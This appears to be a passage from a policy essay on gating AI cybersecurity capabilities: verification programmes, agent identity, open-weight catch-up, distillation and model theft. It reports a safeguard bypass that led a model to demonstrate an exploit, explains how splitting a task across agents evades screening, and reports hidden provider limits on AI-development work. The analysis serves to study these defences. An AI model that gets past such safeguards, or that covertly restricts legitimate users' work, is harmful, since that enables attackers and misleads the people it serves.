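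Legitimate users who can't qualify are then shut out. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that somebody could divert the capability or that local law could force the organisation to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

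### Buying a result instead of using the model

Some customers need only a finished result, such as a corrected piece of code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is much less likely when users receive specific outputs and can't instruct the model themselves. The company's Claude Security product runs Mythos on a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws, with a severity rating and a suggested fix for each, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack.

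This resembles the narrow agent behind a gateway that some designers of agent networks want. It is probably the best practical argument for such networks, since a fixed job leaves the user few ways to divide a task. But one provider can offer many such products from one general model, without a network. The protection also depends on customers scanning only their own code, because a detailed report of a flaw could also help an attacker.

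Anthropic's rules for reselling access follow the same reasoning. An approved security firm can apply to offer a managed service, in which its staff use the model and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. It can also apply to sell a product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from reselling access or passing it on to outside users, and has a separate partner programme for companies that want to serve customers.

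These rules would keep the strongest cybersecurity abilities out of an open market of agents. If an independent agent had reduced safeguards and took instructions from any agent that hired it, its operator would be passing on access to people the provider had never checked. Providers have avoided this problem by mostly limiting access to the approved organisation, but a network spanning many organisations would have to solve it.

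### Identity in a network of agents

Suppose a customer gives a job to an orchestrator, which passes it to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent for the sensitive part. The third company needs to know which agent is calling, which person or organisation is behind the request, and whether anyone has verified that customer for this kind of work. It also needs to know if another operator has withdrawn the customer's approval. A single provider has most of this information in its own account records.

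Existing standards supply some of the means to identify agents and manage their permissions. Since 2025, operators using the Agent2Agent standard have been able to sign an agent's card cryptographically, so that others can detect changes to it and check who signed it. The signature doesn't show that the signer is trustworthy or identify the customer who started the job. Developers mostly manage permissions with OAuth, which lets an app act on someone's account without receiving their password. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, concluded in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (October 2025) that such tools work well within one organisation but less well when agents act across organisations or delegate to further agents, because later companies in the chain may lose track of who authorised what. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology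 asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing identity standards to their agents.

Current practice is more advanced inside a single customer's systems. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting ordinary API keys for Defense Access, and it recommends workload identity federation instead. Anyone who copies an API key can use it. Under workload identity federation, a program gets a short-lived credential from its organisation's own identity system, which confirms the program's identity each time. This identifies the software and the organisation running it. It doesn't show what the work is for or whether an outsider requested it, so it can't replace the list of verified owners that Tomašev and colleagues want for agent markets.

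Even perfect credentials would only tell operators whom they were serving. Operators would still have to refuse some customers, and lose the sale, when a competitor might accept them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how severe safeguard failures are. The draft scale rates a failure by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it affects, and how easily someone could use it or discover it. A shared scale could help companies agree on which failures are urgent, but it wouldn't commit them to refusing the same customers.

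### Models that anyone can download

None of these gates applies to an open-weight model. A hosting company could refuse to run it for someone, but that person could look for another host or use their own machines. So how long a gate can keep an ability from someone depends largely on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. The Singapore Consensus gave a wider range of 3 to 12 months in July 2026. By that range, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, would appear between July 2026 and April 2027. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards.

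These are rough guides, because open-weight models may catch up faster in general ability than in a particular dangerous skill, or the other way round. Distillation can also shorten the delay. A developer uses a provider's own service to collect outputs from a stronger model and trains its own model on them, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says the techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Distillers would then need 10 to 100 times as long to collect the same amount, though they could reduce that time by opening more accounts.

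Any particular ability stays restricted for only a few months to a year or so, even if a gatekeeper keeps restricting the newest ones. If that ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, restricting better models gives much less protection once its own restriction ends.

The delay is most valuable when defenders can use it. The partners in Project Glasswing can repair flaws before attackers have a model that finds them, and the repaired software stays safer after such models become common. Even with this head start, Anthropic says the slow steps are now confirming flaws, reporting them and distributing fixes. Biology has few fixes that work as quickly as a software patch. A few months may help governments prepare for a new pathogen, but governments can't remove people's vulnerability to it the way a software company can remove a flaw.

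Splitting a task among agents doesn't extend the delay before open-weight models can do it, and may shorten that delay. A model that can do the whole task can normally do each part, so the last part should become available no later than the whole. Suppose closed models first became able to do part A 14 months ago, part B 8 months ago, part C 2 months ago and the whole task today. If open-weight models are 6 months behind on everything, anyone can already download models that do A and B, but will have to wait 4 months for one that does C and 6 months for one that does the whole task. Someone who can assemble the parts could therefore do the task two months earlier than someone who needs a single model for all of it.

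Network-level screening weakens even sooner. Once A and B are available elsewhere, a misuser needs only C from a screened service. However well the network's operators share information, they can't see that someone is collecting all three parts, because A and B never pass through the network. Like a single provider, they would have to restrict C by itself, either by checking everyone who wants it or by accepting that they will block some legitimate users.

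How serious a safeguard failure is also depends on what freely available tools can do. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and demonstrated how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic then tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose earlier K2 models are open-weight. Anthropic had an interest in finding that the failure was minor, but comparing the model with others is the right test, because restricting access to an ability provides protection only to the extent that the ability is better than what people can get elsewhere without restriction.

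### One gatekeeper or many

Safeguards are easier to enforce and repair when one company controls access. Within about two weeks of learning about the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and it could apply the classifier to every Fable user at once. In a market of agents, each operator would have to fix its own safeguards, and someone seeking to misuse the agents could look for the operator slowest to do so. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so operators competing for programmers would have a reason to delay a similar fix.

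The same incident shows the risk of depending on one provider. On 12 June, after the government learned of the report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The public didn't regain access to Fable until 1 July, so security teams lost a tool for almost three weeks because of behaviour that, by Anthropic's account, involved only routine defensive work. If there had been several independent providers, more of those teams would probably have had an alternative, unless the order had covered every provider.

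A gatekeeper can also restrict access for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on work to develop advanced language models. The company estimated they would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After criticism, it made the limits visible and apologised for getting the balance wrong. It defended them as a way to avoid speeding up irresponsible developers. But Anthropic competes with the companies that do this work, so outsiders can't easily separate its safety reasons from its commercial ones, and they couldn't examine either while the limits were hidden.

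The power to decide who may defend themselves matters more. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of competitive advantage for security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies. The US government takes part in reviews for the highest tier, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations. A hospital or power company outside the US can do little about either decision, although attackers may threaten it just as much.

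Having several providers reduces a gatekeeper's power without splitting the capability, since a company that Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI, but this also gives misusers a second chance to get access. Clear published criteria, appeals and outside audits could limit that power without adding another gatekeeper, though somebody would have to enforce them.

Splitting a capability across agents has its clearest advantage against theft, but only if each agent is unable to do the whole task, not merely barred by its operator from doing it. Fable and Mythos share one set of parameters, so a single theft would yield everything that Anthropic's classifiers withhold from the public. By comparison, three operators might each face an independent 5 per cent risk of theft in a year. If each holds one part of a barred task, and no part is useful alone, a thief needs all three, which has a probability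 of about 0.01 per cent. But if each operator's "narrow" agent runs on a general model that can do the whole task, one theft is enough, and the probability of at least one is about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single provider.
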